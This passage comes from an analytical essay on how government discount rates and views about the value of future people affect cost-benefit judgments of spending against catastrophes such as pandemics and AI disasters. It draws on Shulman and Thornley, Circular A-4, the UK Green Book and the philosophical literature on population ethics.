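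The usual test is not neutral, though. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complains in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* that the American rate reflects an ethical choice presented as an objective measurement. The research centre CETEx objects to any pure time preference in the British rate, because it favours present people over future ones. An official rate is best understood as a way for a government to act consistently while people still disagree about such questions.

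### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply the ordinary American test to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

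The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, and Shulman and Thornley use $400 billion to be safe. Most of the money is for pandemics. About $176 billion would continue a Biden administration plan for vaccines, protective equipment and related work, and about $122 billion would build and run a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion.

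They assume that the package lowers the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. They have no model of how it would do so, but they argue that, among many worlds like ours, it seems plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points.

The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so if a catastrophe killed 5 billion, any given American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million people, that is 181,500 fewer expected deaths. Valuing each prevented death at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion.

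Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full $400 billion immediately and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% for ten years cuts the benefit to $646 billion, still about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the American years of life saved belong to people already alive, so their share of the discounted benefit alone is worth $517 billion.

With the same figures and a 7% discount rate, the package is justified only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.1 × 400 / 646, or about 0.062 percentage points.

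| Discount rate | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even cut | Break-even cut, counting only Americans now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $646 billion | 0.062 points | 0.077 points |
| 3% | $945 billion | 0.042 points | 0.053 points |
| 2% | $1,042 billion | 0.038 points | 0.048 points |

A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about 5.4% of a 1.85% risk. If the package always removes that fraction of the risk, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe over the decade is about 1.1% at a discount rate of 7%, 0.78% at 3%, or 0.71% at 2%.

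The discount rate matters little here because it applies to only a ten-year wait. The timing of the payments matters about as much. If the government spent $40 billion a year instead of paying everything at once, the break-even cut at a 7% rate would fall from 0.062 to about 0.043 points, almost the same effect as lowering the rate to 3%.

The value placed on life matters more. Using the Transportation Department's central figure of $11.8 million, a rate of 3% and a cut of 0.5 points, Shulman and Thornley get benefits of more than 20 times the cost. As a check in the other direction, they try $100,000 per year of healthy life, a figure closer to those used for judging medical treatments. At 7%, a 0.1-point cut is then worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000 per year, an older threshold that researchers still often cite, it would be worth only half as much,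 and the package as a whole would fail. (Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still pass.)

So little of the package is for AI that this part is worth testing separately. At a 7% discount rate, spending $10 billion on AI safety breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's 10% per century is about 1.05% per decade, so the money would have to remove only about 0.15% of the AI risk. That is a small reduction, but Shulman and Thornley don't separately estimate what the AI spending would achieve. Ord's figure also covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, even without billions of deaths, so the relevant risk may be lower.

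The calculation's largest omission is living people outside the United States. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, fewer than 4% of them American. Shulman and Thornley note that spending $1 trillion on the same reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone, but could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

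### Democratic acceptability

Shulman and Thornley think the overshoot from giving an astronomical future full weight would be a problem in practice as well as in principle. A government that took this view seriously might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build isolated colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut programmes such as Social Security and medical care. Most citizens would withdraw their support, so no democratic government could sustain the policy. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it relies largely on what citizens are willing to pay.

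They also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting the ordinary test, because the most effective measures against extinction already pass it. Further measures add less because they overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either probability reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

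This is a strong argument against giving future people full weight in public budgets, but a much weaker one against the views in between. A government that set M at 3 would not need underground colonies. In the running example, it would ask people to give up 1% of their consumption for ten years, the same as a government that counted only the living, but it would do so once the risk reached 0.28% instead of 0.83%. Voters wouldn't obviously reject that policy, so the political impossibility of an M in the millions doesn't show that M should be close to 1.

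Shulman and Thornley want cost-benefit analysis to include citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, which is the amount people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including those to future generations. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for measures that mainly help people in the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough to fund extensive refuges.

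That amount is only about 4% of $40 billion a year, so it would hardly change the case for the main package. At a 7% discount rate, the existing benefit of $646 billion equals a single payment of about $2,000 per American, so altruism would have to be worth another $2,000 each to double it. But people's concern for the future may be much less fixed than a budget calculation requires. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

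Leaving the matter to willingness to pay also faces a moral objection. Governments do not usually let the people who benefit from pollution decide how much its victims matter, and future people can't vote or pay. This objection is most convincing for people who will exist whatever the government does. For people whose existence depends on avoiding a catastrophe, it holds only if never being born is a loss.

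### American rates in late 2026

Circular A-4 is the guidance that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal agencies on analysing regulations. The 2003 version has a discount rate of 3% for effects on consumption and another of 7% for effects on investment. OMB based the 3% rate on the return on long-term government debt after inflation.

The Biden administration repeated the calculation with newer data and got 1.7%, the average return over the previous thirty years. The draft revision of April 2023 used that figure, but the final version in November used 2% and took effect for proposed rules in March 2024 and for most final rules in January 2025 (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023).

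In 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the revision and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The rates for regulatory analysis in late 2026 are therefore 3% and 7% again. OMB also publishes rates for comparing leases with purchases and for judging cost-effectiveness, most recently in March 2026, but these do not apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment (OMB 2026).

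The reversal makes Shulman and Thornley's package somewhat harder to justify. The package had to cut the risk by 0.038 points at the 2% rate, and now has to cut it by 0.042 points at one official rate and 0.062 at the other. Cordes, one of eight experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the 2003 guidance should still be updated, though he has some reservations.

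### The British rates

Britain's standard discount rate was 3.5% from 2003 until 2026. It came from a version of the Ramsey formula that added 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for rising incomes and 1% for catastrophic risk. Health had a separate rate of 1.5%, which left out the 2% for rising incomes.

In 2026 the government cut the standard rate to 3% and committed to reviewing it every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the reviewers' 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York. HM Treasury changed the Green Book's text on discounting on 28 October. The devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted the Green Book too.

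The reviewers calculated their 3% rate differently from the old formula. They kept pure time preference at 0.5%, cut expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, raised η from 1 to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable. This gives 1.875%. They compared it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, and settled on 2% for risk-free benefits.

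They then added 1% because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy. That 1% replaces the old allowance for catastrophic risk but is unrelated to how long humanity will survive.

For projects that protect society against severe disasters, the reviewers recommended a discount rate of only 1.5%. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Such projects bring the most benefit when people are badly off and an extra pound is worth more to them. Departments would need the Treasury's permission to use this rate.

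The case for the lower rate seems to apply to AI safety work, though it fits some AI disasters better than others. If an AI-enabled attack wrecked the economy but left most people alive, protection against it would be valuable for the reason the reviewers give: the survivors would be poor. Extinction would leave no survivors, so the case for the lower rate would have to rest on something else. In any case, switching from 3% to 1.5% raises the value of a benefit ten years away by only about 16%.

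### Why official rates decline over time

The Green Book introduced declining discount rates in 2003, and many other governments followed. The main reason is uncertainty about long-run growth, which works like Weitzman's averaging of a high rate and a low one. Suppose δ is 0.5%, η is 1.25, and growth is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.5% a year forever. The correct rate is either about 1.1% or about 3.6%. For next year, the average of about 2.4% is a good approximation. But over a century, the higher rate reduces the value of a pound to less than 3 pence, while the lower one reduces it to about 32 pence. The rate for discounting one more year has therefore fallen to about 1.3% by year 100.

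This works only if growth can stay low for a very long time. If good and bad decades alternate, they average out within a century and the rate hardly falls. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 are too small and short-lived to lower the rate much, but that uncertainty about whether the economy might enter a lasting period of slower growth lowers it by about 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

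Under the long-standing British schedule, described by HM Treasury, the rate was 3.5% for the first thirty years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75, and 2.5% after that. These are rates for moving from one year to the next, so the weight of year 100 reflects thirty years at 3.5%, forty-five at 3.0% and twenty-five at 2.5%. Adding up the weights of all future years, with a constant population living one year per head every year, gives

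- 18.6 years from the first thirty years
- 8.6 years from years 31 to 75
- 3.6 years from everything after year 75.

With declining rates, the total is about 31 years, compared with about 29 at a flat 3.5%. The decline adds so little because the early rates have already removed most of the weight. By year 30 a future year counts for 35% of a present one, and by year 75 for only 9%. Lower rates after that increase the weight of very distant years several times over, but it remains tiny, rising from about 0.1% to 0.4% for year 200.

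If someone applied these rates directly to years of life, M would rise only from about 1.5 to 1.6, and p* in the running example would fall from 0.55% to 0.52%. The effect is larger when a schedule starts low, as the table shows. The totals assume that the last rate continues forever.

| British schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | After year 75 | Total at the starting rate | Total with declining rates |
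|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing standard rate | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 29 years | 31 years |
| Reviewers' standard rate | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | 33 years | 37 years |
| Reviewers' rate for disaster protection | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | 67 years | 101 years |

The last two rows are recommendations, which departments may not follow in full. Since 2018, official British calculations of present value have also stopped after 125 years. This takes only about one year off the total for the long-standing schedule, but it would lower the 101 years in the last row to 64. For effects more than 125 years away, the reviewers recommend analysing welfare explicitly instead of relying on a schedule, because small changes in assumptions have enormous effects over that span. They recommend the same for very large projects that could change economic growth. Both recommendations apply to an effort to prevent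 AI catastrophe, since it might determine whether an economy exists in 2150.

For extinction, uncertainty about growth is a much weaker reason for declining rates, because growth roughly cancels out when the loss is lives. A declining rate for lives needs a different justification, such as uncertainty about δ or about later extinction risks.

### Discounting lives as if they were money

The first mistake to avoid in applying an official rate to AI catastrophe is discounting future lives at the rate for money while holding the value of a life constant. That value should rise with incomes.

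The size of the error depends on the rate. In the next table, the population is constant, and incomes and the value of a year of life both grow at 1.5% a year, so the effective discount rate on lives is the official rate minus 1.5 percentage points. Both threshold columns count future people in the running example.

| Official rate | p* with a constant value of life | p* with a rising value of life |
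|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.69% | 0.65% |
| 3% | 0.52% | 0.35% |
| 2% | 0.42% | 0.15% |

Getting the future value of life wrong hardly matters at a 7% discount rate, because distant lives count for almost nothing either way. At 2%, the same mistake nearly triples the threshold, so it matters more the lower a government sets its rate.

Shulman and Thornley make a small version of this error, and it works against their conclusion. They hold the value of a statistical life at $7 million for ten years while discounting at 7%. If that value grew by 1.5% a year, the break-even cut would fall from 0.062 to about 0.053 percentage points. American agencies do raise their figures as real incomes grow, but updating last year's value doesn't project growth into the years when a policy will save lives.

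Britain's separate discount rate for health was a way to avoid the problem. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, one health economist points out that people can't save health as they can money, so discounting it raises different questions.

A single discount rate works only if officials also raise the value of health as incomes grow. At the 1.5% health rate, a year of healthy life 50 years from now counts for about 47% of one today. At 3%, it counts for only 22% if its value stays constant, but about 61% if its value grows by 2% a year, so the new approach could give future health more weight than the old one did. The opposite mistake is to use the 1.5% health rate and also let the value of health rise with income, which accounts for growth twice.

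### Counting deaths but not missing births

Second, a low official rate does not bring future generations into the calculation. Agencies value averted deaths using the value of a statistical life. If everyone dies in 2036, the official loss is therefore the value of the lives of people alive that year. A child who would have been born in 2040 does not die, so that life is not counted at any discount rate.

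The standard method adds little to the years of life of people already alive. Shulman and Thornley put the living's share of American years of life at 80%. The other 20% belong to children born before the catastrophe, so M is only about 1.25 (the simplified population used earlier gives 1.3). Cutting the discount rate from 7% to 2% lowers the break-even cut from 0.062 to 0.038 points because deaths in 2036 then count for more today, but it adds nobody born after 2036.

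A discount rate does not determine whether an agency should count the years that unborn people would have lived. This is easy to miss because agencies do count the distant future in climate policy. Their estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon include losses to people born in 2080, since most climate policies assume that those people will exist and affect how well off they are. Extinction would prevent those people from existing, so to value that loss an agency would have to add the years they would have lived.

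If an agency did include them, its choice of rate would matter much more. With the value of life rising by 1.5% a year, cutting the discount rate from 7% to 2% would lower the threshold in the running example from 0.65% to 0.15%, a factor of more than four. When the agency counts only deaths, the same cut lowers the threshold by a factor of about 1.6.

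## Giving all future people a fixed fraction of full weight

Giving future people a fixed fraction, w, of full weight is an obvious compromise between counting them in full and ignoring those who would never be born, as agencies do when they count only deaths. M is then 1 + wF, where F is the future's years of life divided by the years the living have left. But F may be so large that the living make up only a minor part of the total even when w is very small.

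### Reasons for a partial weight

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, sets out the usual argument for giving unborn people no weight at all. It combines the person-affecting view with the premise that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, nobody would have been worse off. It follows that adding a happy person does not make the world better. Beckstead replies that, by the same reasoning, there is nothing bad about conceiving a child who will live for a few years in pain that nobody can relieve. Some philosophers therefore count future people's bad lives and ignore their good ones. But that implies that extinction is better than a future in which almost everyone has an excellent life and a few people suffer terribly.

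Giving good future lives some weight is a natural response, and special concern for people who already exist is a reason to stop short of full weight. Dasgupta takes this route in a later book. According to the review *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, he wants planners to decide as potential parents would, giving less weight to children they could have than to themselves and the children they already have. His threshold of 0.032% in the comparison with Stern and Nordhaus assumed that unborn people count in full. If they counted for half, it would be about 0.062%. (If each generation applied the same reduction to the next, the weight would shrink with time and no longer be a fixed fraction.)

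Another reason for a partial weight is that creating a happy life may be good, but less good than saving one. The philosopher Jan Narveson described many utilitarians as "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". McMahan is less extreme in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. He thinks that causing someone to exist can be good for that person, though not better than the alternative, and that the reason to benefit an existing person is sometimes stronger than the reason to produce the same well-being by creating someone. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* raises similar doubts about valuing extra lives and prevented deaths equally, though its author would still work on AI risk because he thinks the risk is so large.

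These two reasons imply different weights for a child who will be born in 2030 regardless of what anyone does. Special concern for existing people reduces that child's weight, but the distinction between saving and creating people does not. If the catastrophe comes in ten years, giving full weight to everyone alive at that time lowers the threshold from 0.83% to about 0.64%, before counting anyone who would have been born later.

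Neither reason determines what the fraction should be, and Beckstead's examples support conflicting answers. Suppose a philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten people or pay couples to have ten additional children. Most people would choose the operations. If sight is worth a fifth of everything good in a life, that choice requires giving the additional children's lives less than 20% of full weight.

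Beckstead also uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a health service can afford only one of two screening programmes. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would disable their children. The other advises women with a different condition to wait two months before conceiving, until it has passed. Each programme prevents 1,000 disabilities, but waiting means that different children are born. If future people get 5% of full weight, the advice to wait would have to prevent 20,000 disabilities to be as valuable as preventing 1,000 in children already conceived. Beckstead thinks the weight must be at least 50% to give a plausible answer in this case.

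A low weight is also awkward if it applies only to good lives and bad lives count in full. At a weight of 5%, a future in which 95% of people have good lives and 5% have equally bad ones is worse than extinction, because 0.95 × 0.05 is slightly less than 0.05. At a weight of 1%, about one bad life in a hundred is enough. Applying the same weight to good and bad lives avoids this problem, but it implies that creating a miserable person is hardly worse than letting an existing person have a mild illness.

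### Uncertainty about which view is right

Someone can also arrive at a fraction without believing that future people count for a fraction of anything. Suppose she has a credence of c in the total view, on which every life counts equally, and 1 − c in a view on which only the living count. If the living stand to lose one unit, the expected loss is

(1 − c) × 1 + c × (1 + F) = 1 + cF,

so w is her credence in the total view.

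Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, examine a method that treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The net gain from this sacrifice on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. Under this method, someone should therefore make the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

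Other theories can change how much the future contributes. On a critical-level view, adding a person improves the world only if their well-being is above a fixed level, α. Greaves and Ord show that a 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a critical-level view together work like a 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5. The case for preventing extinction still holds if future lives are comfortably above that lower level, but if most are mediocre, large numbers of them could count against it.

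All of this requires a common scale, because a theory on its own determines how its outcomes compare with one another but not how its units compare with another theory's. The calculation above assumes that a year of life for a living person is worth the same on both views. That is reasonable here because the two views share an account of what is good for a person and differ only in which people count.

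Another approach ignores what the theories are about and makes the gap between the best and worst outcomes the same size on each. If the best outcome is survival and the worst is extinction, both views then treat extinction as equally bad. But the cost of prevention falls on the living, who are only 1 part in 1 + F of what the total view counts, so that cost is tiny on the total view. The multiplier becomes

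M = 1 / (1 − c + c / (1 + F)).

The next table compares the two scales for another million years at today's population, which makes F about 25,000.

| Credence in the total view | M if a living person's year is worth the same on both views | M if extinction is equally bad on both views |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 251 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 2,501 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 12,501 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22,501 | 10 |

With 10% credence in the total view, p* in the running example is about 1 in 300,000 on one scale and 0.75% on the other. A still narrower rule equalises only the stakes in the choice at hand. When there are two options, the choice then follows the view with more than half the credence, so p* drops from 0.83% to about 1 in 3 million as credence in the total view passes 50%.

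The scale in the last column gives moderate answers because, on the total view, it gives a living person's interests less weight the longer humanity could last. This is strange, since discovering that humanity could last ten times longer would make a living person's toothache matter about a tenth as much. The scale that values a living person's year equally avoids this problem, so it is the better choice here. Some philosophers deny that any common scale exists. If they are right, a credence does not yield a value of w.

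### A small fraction of a very large future

If the population stayed at today's level, another million years would contain 25,000 times as many years of life as people alive today have left. With w at 1%, M is 251 and p* is about 1 in 30,000. Even with w at 0.01%, M is 3.5 and p* is 0.24%, which is lower than the threshold for someone who gives full weight to the next century and no weight to anything after it.

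Advocates of space settlement envision futures far larger than a million years on Earth. Bostrom (2003) estimated that the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could support about 10^23 biological humans at once. A century with that population would contain about 30 trillion times as many years of life as people now alive have left. The table shows p* for futures of different sizes and the weight that would make M equal to 3.

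| Future | F | w = 10% | w = 1% | w = 0.01% | Weight needed for M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One century | 1.5 | 0.72% | 0.82% | 0.83% | None below 100% |
| One millennium | 24 | 0.24% | 0.67% | 0.83% | 8.3% |
| One million years | 25,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 0.24% | 0.008% |
| 10^16 lives | 2.5 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1.25 million |
| 10^23 people for a century | 30 trillion | 1 in 360 trillion | 1 in 36 trillion | 1 in 360 billion | 1 in 15 trillion |

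For M to fall between 2 and 10, wF has to be between 1 and 9. So a fixed fraction gives a moderate answer only if it happens to fall within a ninefold range that depends on the size of the future, and nobody can estimate that size so precisely. Beckstead similarly thinks that a weight of 50% does little to reduce the importance of the far future, and that the far future would still be very important at 1%.

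A fixed fraction therefore gives an intermediate threshold only if the future is bounded, the fraction is tiny, or total concern for future people is capped.

Later extinction risk could bound the future by shortening it. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years. A constant risk of 1% a century lowers F from about 30,000 to roughly 300, and a constant risk of 20% a century lowers it to about 12. A weight of 1% gives M = 4 at the 1% risk, and a weight of 10% gives M = 2.2 at the 20% risk.

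But this requires great confidence that the danger will last. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 1% chance that it soon disappears, so that humanity lasts the full million years. The expected value of F rises from 12 to about 313. With a weight of 10%, M rises from 2.2 to about 32, and p* falls from 0.38% to 0.026%.

A tiny fraction is hard to believe. With w at 0.01%, saving one year of a living person's life is as good as adding 10,000 equally good years for people who would otherwise never exist. Few people who value future lives at all would accept that. A tiny credence in the total view and its critical-level relatives is no easier to justify. Greaves and Ord think philosophers have settled so little that an honest inquirer should probably put at least 1% on these views.

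### Extra lives that add less and less

Swamping depends on each life adding the same value however many others there are. A post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2014) traces this to the assumption that the value of a happy life doesn't depend on what happens at other times and places. Without that assumption, each extra life could add less value as the number of lives grows, or the total value could approach a ceiling.

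The table compares a fixed weight of 1% with two rules of this kind. One sets M to 1 + ln(1 + F), which keeps growing, but more and more slowly, as F rises. The other sets it to 1 + 2 × (1 − e^(−F/2)), so future people together never count for more than twice as much as the living. Both rules give the first few future lives nearly full weight.

| Future | M with w = 1% | M with declining value | M with a ceiling |
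|---|---|---|---|
| One century | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| One millennium | 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| One million years | 251 | 11 | 3.0 |
| 10^16 lives | 25,001 | 16 | 3.0 |
| 10^23 people for a century | 300 billion | 32 | 3.0 |

Both rules give usable answers. With declining value, p* stays between 0.026% and 0.43%, even though the largest future in the table is 20 trillion times the size of the smallest.

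The intuition behind such rules may be unreliable. Adding a billion years to human history seems to matter less if humanity has already lasted 100 trillion years than if it has lasted one billion. Beckstead suspects that people are judging the addition as a proportion of the total. In an experiment he cites, participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000.

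A more technical objection comes from *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024), which shows that many theories without independence behave like theories with it when there is a large enough "background population" that our choices cannot affect. Suppose extra lives add less value as the total number of lives grows, and the total already includes a vast number of people in the past or elsewhere. A future life then adds very little, but so does saving a living person, because both add to the same enormous total. The ratio between the two values returns to what it would be at full weight, and so does M.

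The best reply is to apply the declining value only to people who would live after us. An example from Beckstead makes this attractive, although he does not use it for that purpose. In it, world leaders plan an asteroid defence, then learn that huge and happy civilisations once flourished in a region nobody can reach, and decide that human survival matters much less than they thought. That seems a poor reason to cancel the project. Leaving past and unreachable people out of the total avoids this conclusion, but each new generation would then start counting from zero, so plans could become inconsistent over time.

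Moral uncertainty can also undermine a ceiling. With a million-year future, someone who gives a 99% chance that M should be 3 and a 1% chance that every life counts in full gets an average M of about 253. Bostrom made a similar point in 2003, when he noted that his argument needed only some significant part of value to add up without limit.

### Dividing the budget between moral views

Averaging lets the view with the highest stakes dominate, so another response is to avoid averaging. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the idea that someone with a 10% credence in a moral theory should spend 10% of her resources as that theory recommends. This rule needs no common scale for comparing theories, because multiplying all of a theory's values by a million would not increase its share of the budget.

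In the running example, suppose society's credence is 10% in the total view and 90% in a view that counts only the living. Above a risk of 0.83%, the effort is worthwhile on both views and receives the full 1% of consumption. Below 0.83%, it is worthwhile only on the total view, so it receives only that view's 10% share of the money, which is 0.1% of consumption, or about $21 billion a year in the United States. There is no longer a single break-even probability. As the risk falls, spending drops by nine-tenths at 0.83% and then stays at that level until the risk is almost zero, provided the smaller effort still removes a reasonable amount of risk per dollar.

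Splitting a budget this way can ignore how much each view has at stake, so Kaczmarek and colleagues let imaginary representatives of the theories trade. They discuss an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which Jenny gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. The utilitarian representative cares most about the donation, and the common-sense representative cares most about the killing. If they bargain over both decisions together, Jenny lets the two die and donates the money to reduce extinction risk.

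Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the result depends on how one divides up the decisions. If Jenny treats each choice separately, neither representative has anything to trade, and the bargain amounts to a coin toss each time. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider together all the choices she can make now, which here includes both. For a government, that might mean a whole annual budget. The reply is sensible, but it makes the amount spent on AI safety depend on what else happens to be in the budget.

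The method also works better for money than for all-or-nothing decisions. A government must either ban a dangerous training run or allow it. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider either drawing lots or choosing the option most likely to win the draw. If no bargain is possible, the second rule means following the view with the most credence.

### Refusing to act on very small probabilities

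Some people would rather keep ordinary averaging but ignore very small probabilities. They are motivated by cases like Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you an enormous reward. You don't believe him, but he can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt. Handing over the wallet seems foolish, and letting a remote chance of 10^23 people guide your decisions might seem foolish for the same reason.

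The obvious objection is that people are right to act on some small probabilities. Homeowners buy building insurance although the chance of ever making a claim may be well under 1%. Greaves and Ord reply that any change to expected-value reasoning should be limited to absurdly low probabilities and absurdly high stakes. But Beckstead argues that even rejecting long shots at infinitely good outcomes conflicts with other principles that seem very obvious. He has no solution, and recommends that people keep using the inconsistent principles "tastefully".

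Such a local change could remove the supercluster from the calculation, but the 25,000 generations on Earth would remain. Greaves and Ord think that preventing extinction is more like buying insurance than like giving in to the mugger, because a credence of 1% in the total view is not absurdly low. The chance that humanity survives for another million years is not obviously negligible either. In the running example, at a 1% risk, the effort lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction is small, but it is much larger than the chance that the mugger has secret powers.

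Setting the cut-off high enough to exclude a 1% credence would reduce M from 251 to 1, because a cut-off can only include or exclude a moral view, not give it moderate weight.

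## Whether welfare may count for less because it comes later

A pure rate of time preference (δ) keeps enormous futures from dominating a decision without ignoring small probabilities. Suppose 10^23 people were alive 5,000 years from now. At 1% a year, a year of life for all of them would count about as much as a year of life for 20 people today. But later people don't matter less just because discounting them gives manageable answers. Stern thought they matter equally. Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% gives the running example a break-even probability about eleven times as high as Stern's δ does.

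### The case for treating every date alike

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Ramsey called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. *Values in Time Discounting* traces this view back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that immediate and future pleasures differ only in how much pleasure or pain they involve.

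Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism, including John Rawls, also reject giving welfare less weight because it comes later. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends a form of time preference but quotes Toby Ord's remark that philosophers are "nearly unanimous" in rejecting it. Simon Caney, who also rejects it, compares date of birth with race and class. He argues that being born later doesn't make a person less deserving or make their hunger hurt less, so he sees no reason for it to weaken their claim on others.

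Compounding makes the problem much worse over long periods. The table shows how many deaths at a later date count as much as one death today.

| Years from now | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 148 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3.3 million |
| 2,000 | 7.4 | 485 million | 11 trillion |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, preventing one death now is better than preventing a billion deaths about 2,100 years from now. At the same rate, a Roman in 44 BC who could have saved either one neighbour or 900 million people living in 2026 should have saved the neighbour. Few people who discount at 1% would defend that choice, though they might still think 1% is about right for the next fifty years.

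Broome (1992), in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, tests discounting with the case of a person who could live either earlier or later, which frozen embryos have made possible. Suppose the person would be equally well off either way and nobody else would be affected. If the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off people are, neither date is better. But discounting at 1% makes the life worth only 61% as much if it starts fifty years later. Broome is unsure how much this proves, because a supporter of discounting can deny that goodness depends only on how well off people are.

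A constant rate also has strange implications for the past, because if every generation applies it, each has to count earlier people for more than itself. Broome's example is Shakespeare, who seems to have thought that literary fame was a great benefit to an author. At 1% a year, his welfare counts about 60 times as much as ours, so if he was right and the dead can still benefit, promoting his plays becomes a very important cause. It would be more natural for each generation to count itself most and discount both past and future welfare, but then the generations would disagree about which outcomes are best.

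### Zero discounting and sacrifice by the present

Economists' main argument for a positive δ is that a δ of zero can require the present generation to give up far too much. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, restates a version by Tjalling Koopmans. Suppose that nobody can store output, every generation has the same income, and only the first generation can invest. Each unit it gives up yields a thousandth of a unit every year forever. With δ at zero, the gains to later people add up without limit and outweigh any finite loss, so giving up a little more is always better, until the first generation has almost nothing. With δ at 1%, the endless stream is worth only a tenth of a unit today, so the investment isn't worth making.

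An investment open to only one generation is artificial, so Arrow also considers a model in which every generation can invest. With δ at zero, the best share of income to save is 1/η, where η is the parameter from the Ramsey formula. Arrow cites estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which imply saving at least two-thirds of income. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", and very tentatively suggests a δ of about 1%.

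But in Dasgupta's version of the model, with an η of 1.5 and a return of 4%, a δ of 1% only lowers the saving rate from 67% to 50%, which is still far more than most countries save. As Dasgupta argued against Stern, high saving rates can be a reason to raise η instead of δ.

Broome, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, offers a more direct solution. If no generation should have to make extreme sacrifices, the theory can include that as a rule, for example by setting a minimum level of welfare for every generation. The rule would protect people in 2200 as well as people today, whereas discounting protects only whoever is making the decision, by giving less weight to everyone who comes later.

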